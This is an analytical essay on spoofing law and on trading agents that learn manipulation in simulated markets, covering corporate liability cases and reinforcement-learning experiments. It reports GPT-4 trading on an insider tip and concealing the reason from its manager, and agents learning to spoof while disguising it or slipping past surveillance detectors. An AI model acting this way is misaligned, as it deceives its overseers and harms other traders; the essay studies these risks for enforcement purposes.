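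Forbidding the conduct does little to protect a firm. TD Securities, the American brokerage arm of the Canadian bank, had policies against spoofing and dismissed the trader responsible in June 2019. It still had to pay $15 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, $6 million to FINRA and almost $7 million to the SEC, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. Part of the SEC's case was that the firm had breached its separate duty to supervise him.

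But vicarious liability depends on at least one employee having the required state of mind. Suppose a programmer tries to limit losses by adding a rule that cancels partly filled orders. Months later, a trader who doesn't know about the rule makes one side of the quotes much larger than the other. The resulting orders might look like Coscia's, although neither employee intended to mislead anyone.

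A prosecutor might try to add the two people's knowledge together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury do this to decide whether a bank knew it had to report certain cash withdrawals. Courts have been more reluctant when the charge involves deceit. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, another appeals court rejected the approach because the approach would let jurors find that a company had knowingly deceived someone even if no employee had. That seems right for spoofing as well, because combining two innocent plans does not produce an intention to cancel an order before it trades.

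### The firm in British law

British criminal law long held a company guilty of a crime that required a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to represent its "directing mind and will" had committed it. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of one supermarket was too junior to represent a company with hundreds of them. A trader at a large bank would usually have been too junior as well.

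The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed this test from 26 December 2023. It made a company guilty if a senior manager, acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, committed one of a list of economic crimes. The list included creating a misleading impression of a market, an offence under section 90 of the Financial Services Act 2012. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this model to every criminal offence, according to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The new provision, section 250, took effect on 29 June 2026 but changed little for spoofing, which the 2023 Act already covered.

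The argument in a spoofing case is now likely to be about who counts as a senior manager, which depends on what the person does. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the definition is likely to include anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run all or a substantial part of an organisation's activities, or who actually manages those activities.

Diego Urra traded too early for either Act to apply to him, but his job illustrates the test. He ran a government bond desk at Mizuho International, so whether he qualified would depend on whether that desk was a substantial part of the business. Poojan Sheth, his junior colleague, would almost certainly not have qualified. A programmer who controls the main algorithm of a small trading firm might qualify, even with no staff and a modest title. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal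 liability* (2026) notes that if such a person commits the offence, the firm cannot defend itself by pointing to its compliance procedures.

A British prosecutor of Tower would have needed to show that at least one of the traders was a senior manager. The 2023 Act offers another route when the culprit is more junior. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of an offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit and it lacked reasonable procedures to prevent this. But section 90 is not among the offences that count as fraud for this purpose, so the prosecutor would have to present the spoofing as an ordinary fraud, such as a dishonest false representation made to gain money.

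The FCA has less trouble holding firms responsible in civil cases. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), two investment managers had secretly used their employer's authority to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held that the employer knew about the stake because the managers did. It reasoned that the purpose of a rule determines whose knowledge counts, and that a duty to disclose large holdings would be worthless if a company could claim not to know what its own managers had bought. The same reasoning could apply to a ban on misleading orders, because traders place such orders far more often than directors do. In *Da Vinci*, the High Court penalised the company as well as the traders who had used its accounts.

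### Brokers and their customers

A broker that passes on a customer's order does not automatically share the customer's purpose, so a regulator has to prove that the broker had its own guilty state of mind or broke a separate duty to supervise. In the Avalon case, the SEC also sued the broker, Lek Securities, alleging that it had relaxed its controls on layering after Avalon complained about them. Relaxing controls at the suspect's request is much better evidence of knowledge than failing to notice a pattern among millions of orders. Lek and its chief executive settled shortly before the trial.

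Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a firm was acting as a trader or as a broker, because many American firms do both and may send out customers' orders under their own name. In a New York suit over spoofing in a healthcare company's shares, the defendants pointed out that they traded for customers as well as for themselves. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Securities Short Selling Claims*, the judge thought this did not undercut the claim that they had "designed and operated the algorithms" that did the spoofing. That was reasonable at such an early stage, but the plaintiff must still prove later which orders came from the firms' own programs and which from customers.

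### What a private plaintiff can plead from order flow

Northwest Biotherapeutics, a Maryland company that develops cancer vaccines, had even less information to start with than a regulator would. In 2022 it sued seven firms, including Canaccord Genuity, Citadel Securities and Virtu Americas, for allegedly spoofing its shares between December 2017 and August 2022. It alleges that the firms used spoof sell orders to buy the shares cheaply. Northwest says it sold 274 million of its own shares at depressed prices in this period.

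Northwest's lawyers, Cohen Milstein, had to describe the firms' intent in the complaint without access to the firms' code or internal messages. Their *Protecting market participants from manipulative trading* explains that they search order data for patterns that courts have associated with spoofing, such as cancelling large orders soon after small orders on the opposite side fill.

Since 1995, anyone suing for securities fraud in the United States has had to state facts that give rise to a strong inference of scienter, and the Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent one. Two rules from the federal appeals court for New York make this high standard easier to meet. A plaintiff can sue a company without naming the guilty employee if the facts strongly suggest that there was one. A claim of manipulation can also be less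 specific than a claim about a false statement, since some facts may be known only to the defendant. Northwest relied on this second rule in its *Plaintiff's Response to Defendants' Objections to Magistrate Judge Stein's Report and Recommendation* (2025).

In December 2023, Magistrate Judge Gary Stein rejected the firms' argument that Northwest had not adequately alleged scienter, and Judge Gregory Woods adopted his recommendation in February 2024. The court therefore accepted a complaint in which Northwest inferred intent from repeated order patterns without identifying a trader or a line of code. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so nobody had yet tested whether the patterns had an innocent explanation.

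The allegations will need testing. In his *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Stein put the number of alleged episodes at 2,849. Split equally among seven firms, that is about 407 each, or one every three trading days. Cohen Milstein's summary of the case says spoofing occurred on 395 of 1,171 trading days. But Northwest's lawyers chose the filter, and neither figure means much without comparable figures for other companies' shares. Northwest's best chance of better evidence is discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, because it could then ask for the programs and the names of the people who ran them.

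Unlike a regulator, a private plaintiff must also connect the spoofing to its own losses. Woods dismissed the complaint in 2024 only because Northwest had not explained this connection. Northwest had often sold shares at prices calculated from recent closing prices, sometimes averaged over several days, so spoofing late one afternoon could affect a sale a week later. It added these pricing formulas to a new complaint. In March 2025, Woods let the claims proceed for some of the losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities, Virtu Must Face Biotech Stock Spoof Suit* (2025). Northwest and Canaccord told the court in the spring of 2026 that they wanted to settle. Bloomberg Law's *Northwest Bio Settles With Canaccord in Stock Manipulation Suit* (2026) reported on 1 May that the other six firms remained in the case.

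### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

If discovery reveals the code, a court may have to decide whose knowledge matters, and when. The fullest discussion is in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract case that did not involve manipulation. B2C2 used an algorithm to make markets on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems emptied most of the order book, and the exchange's software began automatically closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade. To close them, it bought ether from B2C2 at about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, so B2C2 sued.

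Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. Its program set the price, and Maxime Boonen, a director, had written most of that program. He had set a fallback price of ten bitcoin for times when the order book was too thin for the program to calculate one.

Four of the five judges looked to Boonen's knowledge. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* summarises the reasoning that such a program is bound by its programmer's parameters and generally does only what it was programmed to do. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage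 of this. It found neither, so B2C2 won on the contract.

The trial judge considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The appeal judges also considered what he knew from then until each contract was made, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. This is an important improvement because otherwise someone could write a program innocently, discover that it was exploiting other people's errors, and leave it running with no legal risk.

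Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it unrealistic to judge an extraordinary trade by what a programmer had foreseen months earlier. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trades. In his view, any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and he would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

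His approach is attractive for deciding who should keep an accidental windfall, since a court can reverse a trade without accusing anybody of wrongdoing. It would be dangerous in a spoofing case, because a reasonable observer's conclusion that a program's cancellations were manipulative would not show that the programmer had intended them to be. The majority's approach fits spoofing better and resembles the American court's treatment of Coscia's instructions to Park. Even so, *Quoine* concerned knowledge of other people's mistakes, while a spoofing charge requires a purpose. Boonen was also both B2C2's director and its programmer, so the court did not have to deal with an outside contractor like Thakkar, whose knowledge might not be his client's.

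The majority confined its rule to deterministic programs because the rule depends on the programmer having set the conditions for every trade. This is a good reason, but determinism isn't quite the right test of whether the programmer set those conditions. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes deterministic algorithms as applying pre-programmed rules and giving the same output for the same input, but a program can do one without the other. A rule-based program that waits a random fraction of a second before each order is not deterministic, although its programmer understands it perfectly. A learned trading agent may place the same order every time it receives the same market data once its training has finished, yet nobody chose the conditions for that order. Its programmer would have had a goal for the training and perhaps some worries about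 the result, but not a plan to cancel orders.

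## What trading agents have learned to do in experiments

An agent trained only to make money could learn to place large orders and cancel them. Researchers have looked for this behavior in simulated markets since at least 2015. Their results depend heavily on how much of the manipulation they built in. Some gave the agent an action that already counted as manipulative, while others gave it ordinary orders and cancellations and watched how it used them. The results also depend on whether the simulated market reacted to the agent, because an agent can't learn to manipulate a market that doesn't respond to it.

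### How an agent learns from rewards

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent gets an observation, such as how many shares it holds and which side of the order book is larger. It then chooses one of the actions its designers allow, which might include buying, selling, and placing or cancelling an order. The state of the market changes, and the agent receives a reward, such as the profit from a sale less any fees. Training gradually changes its policy so that it collects more reward over time.

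Q-learning, a common method, estimates a value for each action in each situation:

value of an action = expected reward now + γ × value of the best action in the situation that follows

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent starts with guesses and corrects them as it sees what happens. It has to try some actions that look unpromising, or it would never find out that its guesses were wrong.

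An action can have a high value even if it earns nothing itself. Suppose an agent holds shares that it could sell now for a profit of $20. It could instead place a large bid, which costs $1 in fees but attracts other buyers. The shares then sell for a profit of $50 at the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the bid is worth −1 + 0.9 × 50, or $44, so the agent will learn to bid first. But if somebody fills the bid one time in ten, leaving the agent with a $200 loss and no sale, the bid's value falls to $19.50 and the agent will learn to sell at once.

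This calculation does not refer to other traders' beliefs. The agent only has to learn that sales go better after a large bid, whatever the reason.

### Manipulation that the researchers built in

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled a trader building a portfolio of two futures contracts in a rising market. The model was a small grid in which each square stood for a different mix of contracts, and a blocked square meant the trader could not find anyone to trade with. The trader could trade honestly or take a manipulative action, which moved the blockage out of the way. That single action covered the whole scheme of placing a large false order, cancelling it and trading at a better price.

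Each move carried a penalty of 1, and reaching the target portfolio gave a reward of 1. From the square next to the blockage, spoofing reached the target in two moves and honest trading in four. Raising the penalty for manipulative actions to 4.53, to represent a fine, made honest trading the best choice in every square. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, since spoofing was still among the best choices in some squares even when it moved the blockage only one time in ten.

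Unsurprisingly, an agent built to maximise profit chooses manipulation when its designers include that option, the manipulation works and nobody punishes it. The researchers also calculated the best choices from the complete rules of the grid, so the agent had nothing to discover. They chose this grid partly because manipulation might not have been profitable in others. The result about fines is more useful because it shows that a penalty can change a learned policy if it is part of the reward. A fine that a regulator imposes on the firm two years later has no effect on the agent until somebody retrains it or switches it off.

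Researchers can also use the reward to give an agent a motive to manipulate, and let it find the method. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), a simulated trader could profit from a benchmark as well as from its trades. Don Wilson's firm had a similar incentive, since its bids raised the value of a position it already held. The simulated manipulator gave up some trading profit but gained more on the benchmark. Total gains across the market rose, but only because they included this benchmark profit. Gains from trading fell, and outsiders with the opposite stake in the benchmark would normally lose too. A 2021 draft by Barr and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning, Algorithms, and Manipulation Law*, bases its simulation on this work and also makes legal proposals.

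The word "manipulator" can be misleading in this literature. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an agent that received a bonus for trading often. The agent learned to move in and out of its positions, but it could not have manipulated a price because it trained on recorded cryptocurrency prices, which its trades could not change.

### Spoofing with ordinary orders

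Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether a trading agent would learn to spoof on its own. The simulated market had 1,010 other traders. Five hundred placed orders at random around a private valuation, and another 500 traded when the price differed from their own estimate of the asset's value. The remaining ten were fast traders that predicted short-term price moves from the order book, so they were the ones a spoofer could fool.

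The learning agent observed a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, whether selling them would meet its profit target and whether it had unfilled orders. It could take six actions, none of which was spoofing in itself: buy at once, bid slightly below the market, sell its shares, cancel its orders, replace its bid at a new price or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed position, less a small charge for every message to the exchange.

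Byrd first trained a restricted agent that could only buy, sell or wait, and it made an average of $405 a day. The unrestricted agent, which could take all six actions, made an average of between $23,644 and $120,997, depending on the size Byrd set for its passive bids. Most of the money came from the fast traders that watched the order book. They lost an average of $1,776 against the restricted agent and at least $118,565 against the unrestricted one.

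Byrd had also trained a detector to score spoofing on a scale from 0 to 1. The unrestricted agent scored 0.755 on average, compared with 0.842 for a spoofing program that Byrd had written by hand and zero for an honest one. The agent occasionally lost very large amounts, probably because other traders had filled its large bids.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to spoof without being told to, but Byrd had made the task fairly easy. The agent had the same observations and actions as the hand-written spoofing program, so Byrd already knew that they allowed a profitable spoofing strategy. There were few of them, so the agent had few strategies to search. One of the actions, replacing a bid as the price moves, is what a spoofer needs to keep an order from filling, although honest traders use it too.

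The detector's score is weaker evidence than the fast traders' losses. The detector used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation, and whether it was on the buying or selling side. In Byrd's tests, the pattern of orders and cancellations alone separated the hand-written spoofer from everyone else almost perfectly. This would be harder in a real market, where honest traders cancel nearly all their orders.

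In a final experiment, Byrd used the detector during training to discourage suspicious sequences. The agent's average score from the detector fell below 0.1, and it still made about $20,000 a day. Byrd concluded that it had learned to trade profitably without spoofing. But the fast traders were still losing nearly fifty times as much as they had against the restricted agent, so the new agent may have found a way to mislead them that the detector missed.

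### When the agent does better if its large order trades

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), took a more general approach. They worked out the best strategy for a market maker in a model of the order book, and so what any algorithm that learns the best strategy would do. The market maker observes its inventory and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. It can place a small or large order at the best price on either side, trade immediately or do nothing. Orders that haven't filled disappear before the next step. Its reward is:

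reward = change in wealth − α × (inventory)²

A larger α makes the market maker more averse to holding inventory, whether it has bought too much or sold too much. Spoofing in this model is a large order on one side followed, at the next step, by an order on the other side. No single action is spoofing, but the researchers supplied half of the sequence, a large order that never stays for more than one step.

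One study found that spoofing can be the best strategy if two main conditions hold. In a buy-heavy book, a sell order must be more likely to fill than a buy order, and in a sell-heavy book the reverse must be true. If a large order can also tilt the book, the algorithm will learn to spoof for some range of α. Nasdaq data from April 2023 met the conditions for all six companies in the study, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco.

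The Cisco data show why the market maker's attitude to inventory matters. An order to sell at the best price had a 6.7% chance of filling within five seconds in a sell-heavy book, and a 17.7% chance in a buy-heavy one. If the book stays sell-heavy, a market maker that wants to sell has a 13.0% chance of at least one sale in two five-second attempts. If it instead uses the first five seconds to place a large bid that makes the book buy-heavy, its chance of a sale in the next five is 17.7%. But a bid in a sell-heavy book has an 18.5% chance of filling, and a fill would leave the market maker with more shares, so it will take this risk only if α is low enough.

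A market maker that can tolerate extra inventory may even do better if the large order fills, because it can earn the spread by buying at the bid and then selling in the tilted book. In an example using Amazon data, spoofing was the best strategy only when the agent's expected reward was higher with a fill. With Cisco data, spoofing could be the best strategy whether or not the expected reward was higher with a fill, depending on α.

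If an agent is better off when its order fills, the order hardly fits the American definition of spoofing, which requires an intent to cancel before execution. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), a doctoral thesis containing a later version of the model, therefore calls the whole pattern "quote-based manipulation". It reserves "spoofing" for cases where the market maker prefers that the large order doesn't fill, which is a better use of the word. Two agents may place the same orders in the same sequence, and only the reward each expects from a fill would show whether it is spoofing.

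The Nasdaq data do not prove that a false order would have the same effect as a real one. Good news may both make the book buy-heavy and bring in buyers who fill the offers, whereas a spoofer tilts the book without any news. In the basic model, a large order always tilts the book and other traders always respond as usual. Cartea and colleagues found that spoofing can still be profitable if the order only makes a tilt more likely.

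The basic model also allows at most one unit of the large order to be filled, which removes most of the risk that Diego Urra faced with his bid for 444 lots. Manipulation can still arise when the thesis allows more than one fill. But the agent's orders never affect the asset's underlying value, so the agent gains only from better chances of trading.

### Manipulation without cancelled orders

An agent can also profit by moving the price with real trades. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a simulated market that has no order book. At each of 21 steps, the agent buys or sells a quantity *v*, which is negative for a sale, and the whole quantity trades. Three equations describe the effect:

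market price after the trade = market price before it + *f*(*v*) + random noise

price the agent pays or receives = market price before the trade + κ*v*

*f*(*v*) = θ × |*v*|^δ for a purchase, and −θ × |*v*|^δ for a sale

The first equation gives the lasting effect of a trade on the market. The second adds a temporary effect, which makes a purchase more expensive and a sale less profitable. The exponent δ is less than 1, so doubling the size of a trade less than doubles its lasting effect. In the experiments δ was 0.1, so a trade twenty times as large moved the market about 1.35 times as far.

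The agent had to start and finish with no holdings, so its purchases and sales added up to zero. This round-trip constraint meant that it could not simply buy an asset and count on it rising. Since the noise averages zero, any expected profit had to come from the agent's own effect on the price:

expected profit = −Σ [*f*(*v*) at each step × sum of all later trades] − κ Σ *v*²

The first part is positive if the agent raises the price before selling, and the second is always a cost. Many small purchases followed by one large sale can make the total positive. In the experiments θ was 0.0001 and κ was 0.0003. Suppose the agent buys 0.07 units at each of the first 20 steps and sells all 1.4 units at the last step.

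- Each purchase raises the market price by about 0.000077, so the 20 purchases raise it by 0.00153.
- The average purchase costs 0.00075 more than the starting price.
- The temporary effect takes 0.00042 off the final sale, so the agent sells at 0.00111 above the starting price.
- The profit is 0.00036 a unit, or about 0.0005 in total.

The final sale then lowers the market price by only 0.0001, and the agent has already been paid. If δ were 1, so that the lasting effect grew in proportion to the size of the trade, every round trip would lose money at these values of θ and κ.

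Economists call this price manipulation because the trader expects to profit from a round trip solely through its effect on the price. Their definition doesn't require the trader to deceive anyone, so it differs from the legal one.

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained the agent on 500 simulated runs without giving it these equations. It observed only the current step, its holdings and the market price. One neural network chose the trades while another estimated how much reward they would bring. The agent learned to buy over the first 20 steps and sell everything at the last step, as in the example.

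The experiment's design helped the agent, however. The reward formula counted the value of a purchase as a gain, which encouraged the agent to buy, and the round-trip constraint then forced the final sale. When the researchers reversed the sign in the formula, the agent sold first instead. The agent mainly had to learn how much to trade, and it became less aggressive as training went on.

The researchers tested the agent on 1,000 new runs at each of three levels of volatility (the size of the random price moves) and compared it with two strategies calculated from the true equations. The table shows average profits in units of 0.0001. The *p*-value in brackets is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

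| Strategy | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 5 (0.001) | 5 (0.01) | 11 (0.40) |
| Best strategy with one buying speed and one selling speed | 13 (0.01) | 14 (0.07) | 32 (0.48) |
| Best strategy a numerical search could find | 23 (0.02) | 25 (0.11) | 48 (0.58) |

At the intermediate volatility of 0.003, only the trained agent made a statistically significant profit. It earned less on average than the two strategies based on the true equations, but its results varied much less from run to run.

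A fairer comparison is with a trader who knows the form of the equations but has to estimate θ, κ and δ from data. Using 500 simulated sets of trades at intermediate volatility, this trader estimated δ as 0.79 instead of 0.1 and lost money on average. With 5,000 sets, the trader roughly broke even, which Tsaknaki and colleagues count as a success, although only 5% of the repetitions gave a significant result, about as many as chance would produce. At the lowest volatility, the trader with 5,000 sets earned more on average than the trained agent.

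No method made a statistically significant profit at the highest volatility, which the researchers had based on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The opportunity to profit remained, because random noise does not change the expected profit, but 1,000 runs were too few to distinguish a small profit from luck. The agent's clearest successes came in markets much calmer than the one the researchers considered realistic.

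Measures of cancelled orders would not detect this agent, because all its orders are filled. The American spoofing ban would not apply to it either. A prosecutor alleging price manipulation would have to explain why a price at which the agent really traded was artificial, which the CFTC failed to do in its case against Wilson. Athena's buying in the last two seconds of the trading day is the closest case in this respect.

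An earlier experiment by Mizuta (2020) produced a similar result with a different learning method, a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful of many candidate strategies. As Tsaknaki and colleagues describe it, the algorithm found a way to push a price up and then sell. The other simulated traders followed trends, so the algorithm's purchases drew in more buyers.

### Traders built on language models

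A language model may have learned about spoofing from its training text, in which case it would not need thousands of trials to discover it. The best-known experiment on misconduct by a language model acting as a trader concerned insider trading rather than spoofing. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio and gave it a confidential tip. GPT-4 traded on the tip even though it had been told that the company's management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. The experiment showed that a model could break a rule it had been given, but the researchers had supplied the opportunity, and trading on a tip, unlike spoofing, doesn't require sending a false signal to the market.

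In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) gave newer models a more ordinary task. In each period, the traders privately learned what an asset was worth and chose how much to buy or sell. The price rose or fell with the total of all orders, including some random ones. Tran and Yu instructed each model to maximise its total profit and did not mention competition or collusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the level expected of competing traders.

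This result is reassuring about collusion, but the models had no way to spoof in this task because each trader submitted one order per period, and that order always executed. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, is also limited as evidence because it describes flash crashes and tacit collusion as plausible risks, based on how such agents might interact.

Collusion is a different harm from spoofing, because colluding traders share profits by competing less and need not mislead anyone about supply or demand. Tran and Yu argue that traders are colluding only if they punish a member who starts competing harder. They tested this by copying a running market, forcing one trader in the copy to compete harder, and watching its rival. Simple Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to cartel-level trading, but the rival did not react at all. Their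 cautious trading came instead from a flaw in how they learned, since random price moves had made larger orders look bad. The two harms can also occur together. In experiments by Cartea and colleagues, two learning market makers in the same market could learn to coordinate their spoofing.

### What a simulated market leaves out

The table compares how manipulation could arise in each simulation and whether the market responded.

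| Study | Source of the manipulation | What responded to the agent | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | A ready-made action | The availability of trades, by assumption | Which actions were best |
| Shearer and Rauterberg | A stake in a benchmark | The benchmark | Gains and losses from trading and from the benchmark |
| Byrd | A sequence of ordinary actions | Other simulated traders, and through them the price | Profits and a detector's score |
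| Cartea and colleagues | A sequence that includes a large, short-lived order | The chance of a fill, but not the asset's value | When spoofing is the best strategy |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | The size and timing of real trades | The price, through a fixed equation | Profit over 1,000 runs |
| Aldridge and colleagues | A bonus for frequent trading | Nothing | Returns, volatility and periods of loss |
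| Tran and Yu | None; the study tested for collusion | The price and the rival trader | The rival's response to a forced change |

Byrd's fast traders followed the same rule however much money they lost. In a live market, the victims can learn too, as Citadel Securities did when it built a detector for Igor Oystacher's orders. Other traders might stop relying on the visible order book, which would make spoofing less profitable. Similarly, in the market that Tsaknaki and colleagues simulated, nobody notices that the price is too high and sells. The agent's effect on the price never fades, but in a real market it might fade before the agent could sell.

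These experiments also cannot show how common learned manipulation is. The researchers were looking for it, and several of them chose conditions in which they knew it could be profitable. An investigator who wants to use Bayes' rule needs to know what share of learned agents spoof, and a simulation designed to make spoofing possible cannot supply that number. The simulated profits also don't account for everything that might discourage a live agent, such as an exchange's limits on messages or a broker that closes the account.

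Some of the simplifications could make learned manipulation look less likely than it is. Byrd's agent knew only a handful of yes-or-no facts and trained for ten simulated days. An agent with more data and a wider choice of orders might find strategies that the researchers did not think to allow. An agent's good behavior in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere, especially if the simulation left out traders who react to the order book.

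Many developers test strategies on recorded prices. An agent trained only on a recording can't learn that its orders influence other traders, because placing and canceling a large order changes nothing in the recording. At most, the agent will learn that it wasted the fees. If it keeps learning in a live market, its orders will begin to have effects, and it could then discover spoofing.

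## What evidence remains when a strategy was learned

Suppose an exchange notices that a learned trading agent keeps placing large bids, selling small quantities while those bids are in the book, and then cancelling the bids. An investigator can measure this pattern as easily as a human trader's. Explaining it is harder, because the usual arguments for inferring purpose from a pattern are about people. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), partner Joe Hall points out that the law on manipulation has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market. To find such an actor here, the investigator has to look at the people who trained the agent, chose it and kept it running.

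### What becomes of the older evidence

The Upper Tribunal found that Diego Urra knew his large orders were likely to influence other traders, which is an easy inference about someone who ran a government bond desk. The tribunal could also compare his explanation with his trading and disbelieve it. Neither step works for an agent that learned its strategy, because its policy need not include any model of other traders' beliefs and nobody can cross-examine it.

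An agent's pattern is in one respect more informative than a person's, because training strengthens behaviour that increases the reward, while people have habits that do nothing for them. If the agent trained in a market that reacted to its orders, a persistent pattern of large cancelled bids is probably there because it increased the reward. But training can also go wrong, as it did for Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders.

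Order flow can also become harder to interpret. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model learned to spoof and to make its spoofing look like legitimate market making. A firm could get a similar result by accident if it penalised its agent in training for setting off the firm's surveillance alerts. The agent might stop spoofing, or it might learn to spoof without triggering the alerts.

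Michael Coscia's program contained explicit cancellation rules. The code for a learned agent describes the training procedure and the permitted orders, but the agent's behaviour depends on weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training, so no line of code specifies that it should cancel a bid when an offer fills. The code is still worth reading, because developers often surround the learned part with ordinary rules, such as size limits and timers. If the suspicious cancellations come from a hand-written timer, the older methods still apply.

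Coscia's programmer could explain what each rule was for, but the developer of a learned agent may truthfully say that they rewarded it for making money and don't know why it placed a particular bid. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation that people program or train an agent to commit from misconduct that an agent arrives at while pursuing a business objective, and warns that enforcement authorities could find it extremely difficult to tell the two apart. That is right if authorities have only the orders. They have a better chance if they also have the training records, and they can at least ask what the developer saw.

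| Evidence | Use against a trader or a written program | What remains for a learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order-flow measures | Show a pattern and support an inference about what the trader wanted | Show the pattern, but not what any person wanted |
| The suspect's explanation | A court can test it and disbelieve it | Only a language model can give one, and it may be wrong |
| Source code | May contain the cancellation rule | Contains the reward, the permitted orders and any hand-written limits |
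| The programmer's testimony | Explains what each rule was for | Explains the training and what the developers noticed |
| Messages | May reveal the plan | May reveal what people hoped for, noticed or tolerated |
| Test results | Show what the rules do | Show what the firm could have known before launch |
| Rerunning the program | Confirms the effect of a rule | Shows how a version behaves, if the firm saved it |

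### Records of training and deployment

A reward of profit less fees is poor evidence of a developer's purpose, because every trading firm wants profit. A penalty for holding too much inventory is equally innocent. It would be much more suspicious if the reward treated the same event differently depending on which order it came from:

reward = profit − fees − *c* × lots filled from large orders

*c* is the size of the penalty. A firm worried about inventory would penalise its total position, regardless of which orders created it. With this formula, the agent instead learns to avoid fills only on its large orders. Coscia's rule on partial fills had the same effect. Who made such a change, and when, could be as important as the formula.

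The absence of a penalty for spoofing is weaker evidence. But Byrd showed in 2022 that an agent trained only on profit could learn to spoof, so a developer in 2026 has less excuse for not considering the possibility. It would be stronger evidence if the firm had used such a penalty and removed it because profits were too low.

The investigator can also request records of the market the agent was trained in, to see whether prices there responded to the orders it displayed. If they didn't, the developers could hardly have trained it to spoof on purpose. The cancelled bids must then have another cause, such as repricing or learning that continued after launch, and the investigator needs the log of updates to the live agent to check for continued learning.

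If the simulated traders did react to the agent's orders, the agent could have learned to mislead them. This alone isn't much evidence against the developers, since a careful firm also wants a realistic market for its tests. A simulator that let large orders influence other traders but rarely filled them would be more suspicious, because an agent trained there would rarely face the main risk of spoofing, that its orders will be filled. Even so, the developers might have left out that risk for simplicity, as Cartea and colleagues mostly did in their basic model.

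Training the same design several times usually produces different policies, so a firm may have many versions to choose from. If the developers saw that one version made its money while its large orders sat unfilled, and preferred it to a less profitable version that traded normally, they chose that behaviour, which is close to writing it themselves. If they ranked the versions only by profit, they might have picked the same version without knowing why it was profitable. An investigator should therefore collect the rejected versions too, along with whatever the developers used to compare them.

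Test reports prove knowledge only for people who read them, so comments, meeting notes and replies are important to show who did. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises firms that use AI trading tools to document what their users intend and to audit the algorithms regularly. This is good advice, but a statement of good intentions is easy to write, and an audit can hurt the firm that commissions it, because a firm that finds the pattern and does nothing is in a worse position than one that never looked. The rule on deliberate blindness only partly removes the incentive not to look, because it doesn't apply to a firm that never suspected anything.

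Changes to a model can be evidence against a person even if nobody can explain the trades that followed. According to FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025), the SEC accused Jian Wu of secretly manipulating at least fourteen of the investment firm's models between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his pay. The alleged victim was his employer, not the market, but the accusation concerns what Wu did to the models, so the SEC doesn't have to explain each trade.

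The available evidence depends on what the firm has kept. If an agent goes on learning after launch, the version that placed an order on Monday may no longer exist by Friday. To test that version, an expert needs dated copies of the weights and a record of what the agent observed before each order. Without them, the expert can test only a later version, and the firm can argue that the earlier one behaved differently.

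### When a firm's ignorance ends

In this invented example, a firm trains an agent to trade a bond future and, over five months, learns more about what the agent does.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What a regulator could argue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | A researcher starts training the agent on recorded prices. The reward is profit less fees. | Ignorance |
| 6 July | She moves it to a simulator in which other traders react to the visible book. Its profit doubles. | Ignorance, though she might wonder why |
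| 31 August | Her test report compares two versions. A earns €9,000 a day and fills 22% of its large orders. B earns €16,000 and fills 0.3%. The head of the desk reads only the profits and chooses B. | Carelessness |
| 14 September | B goes live and places about 500 large orders a day. | Carelessness |
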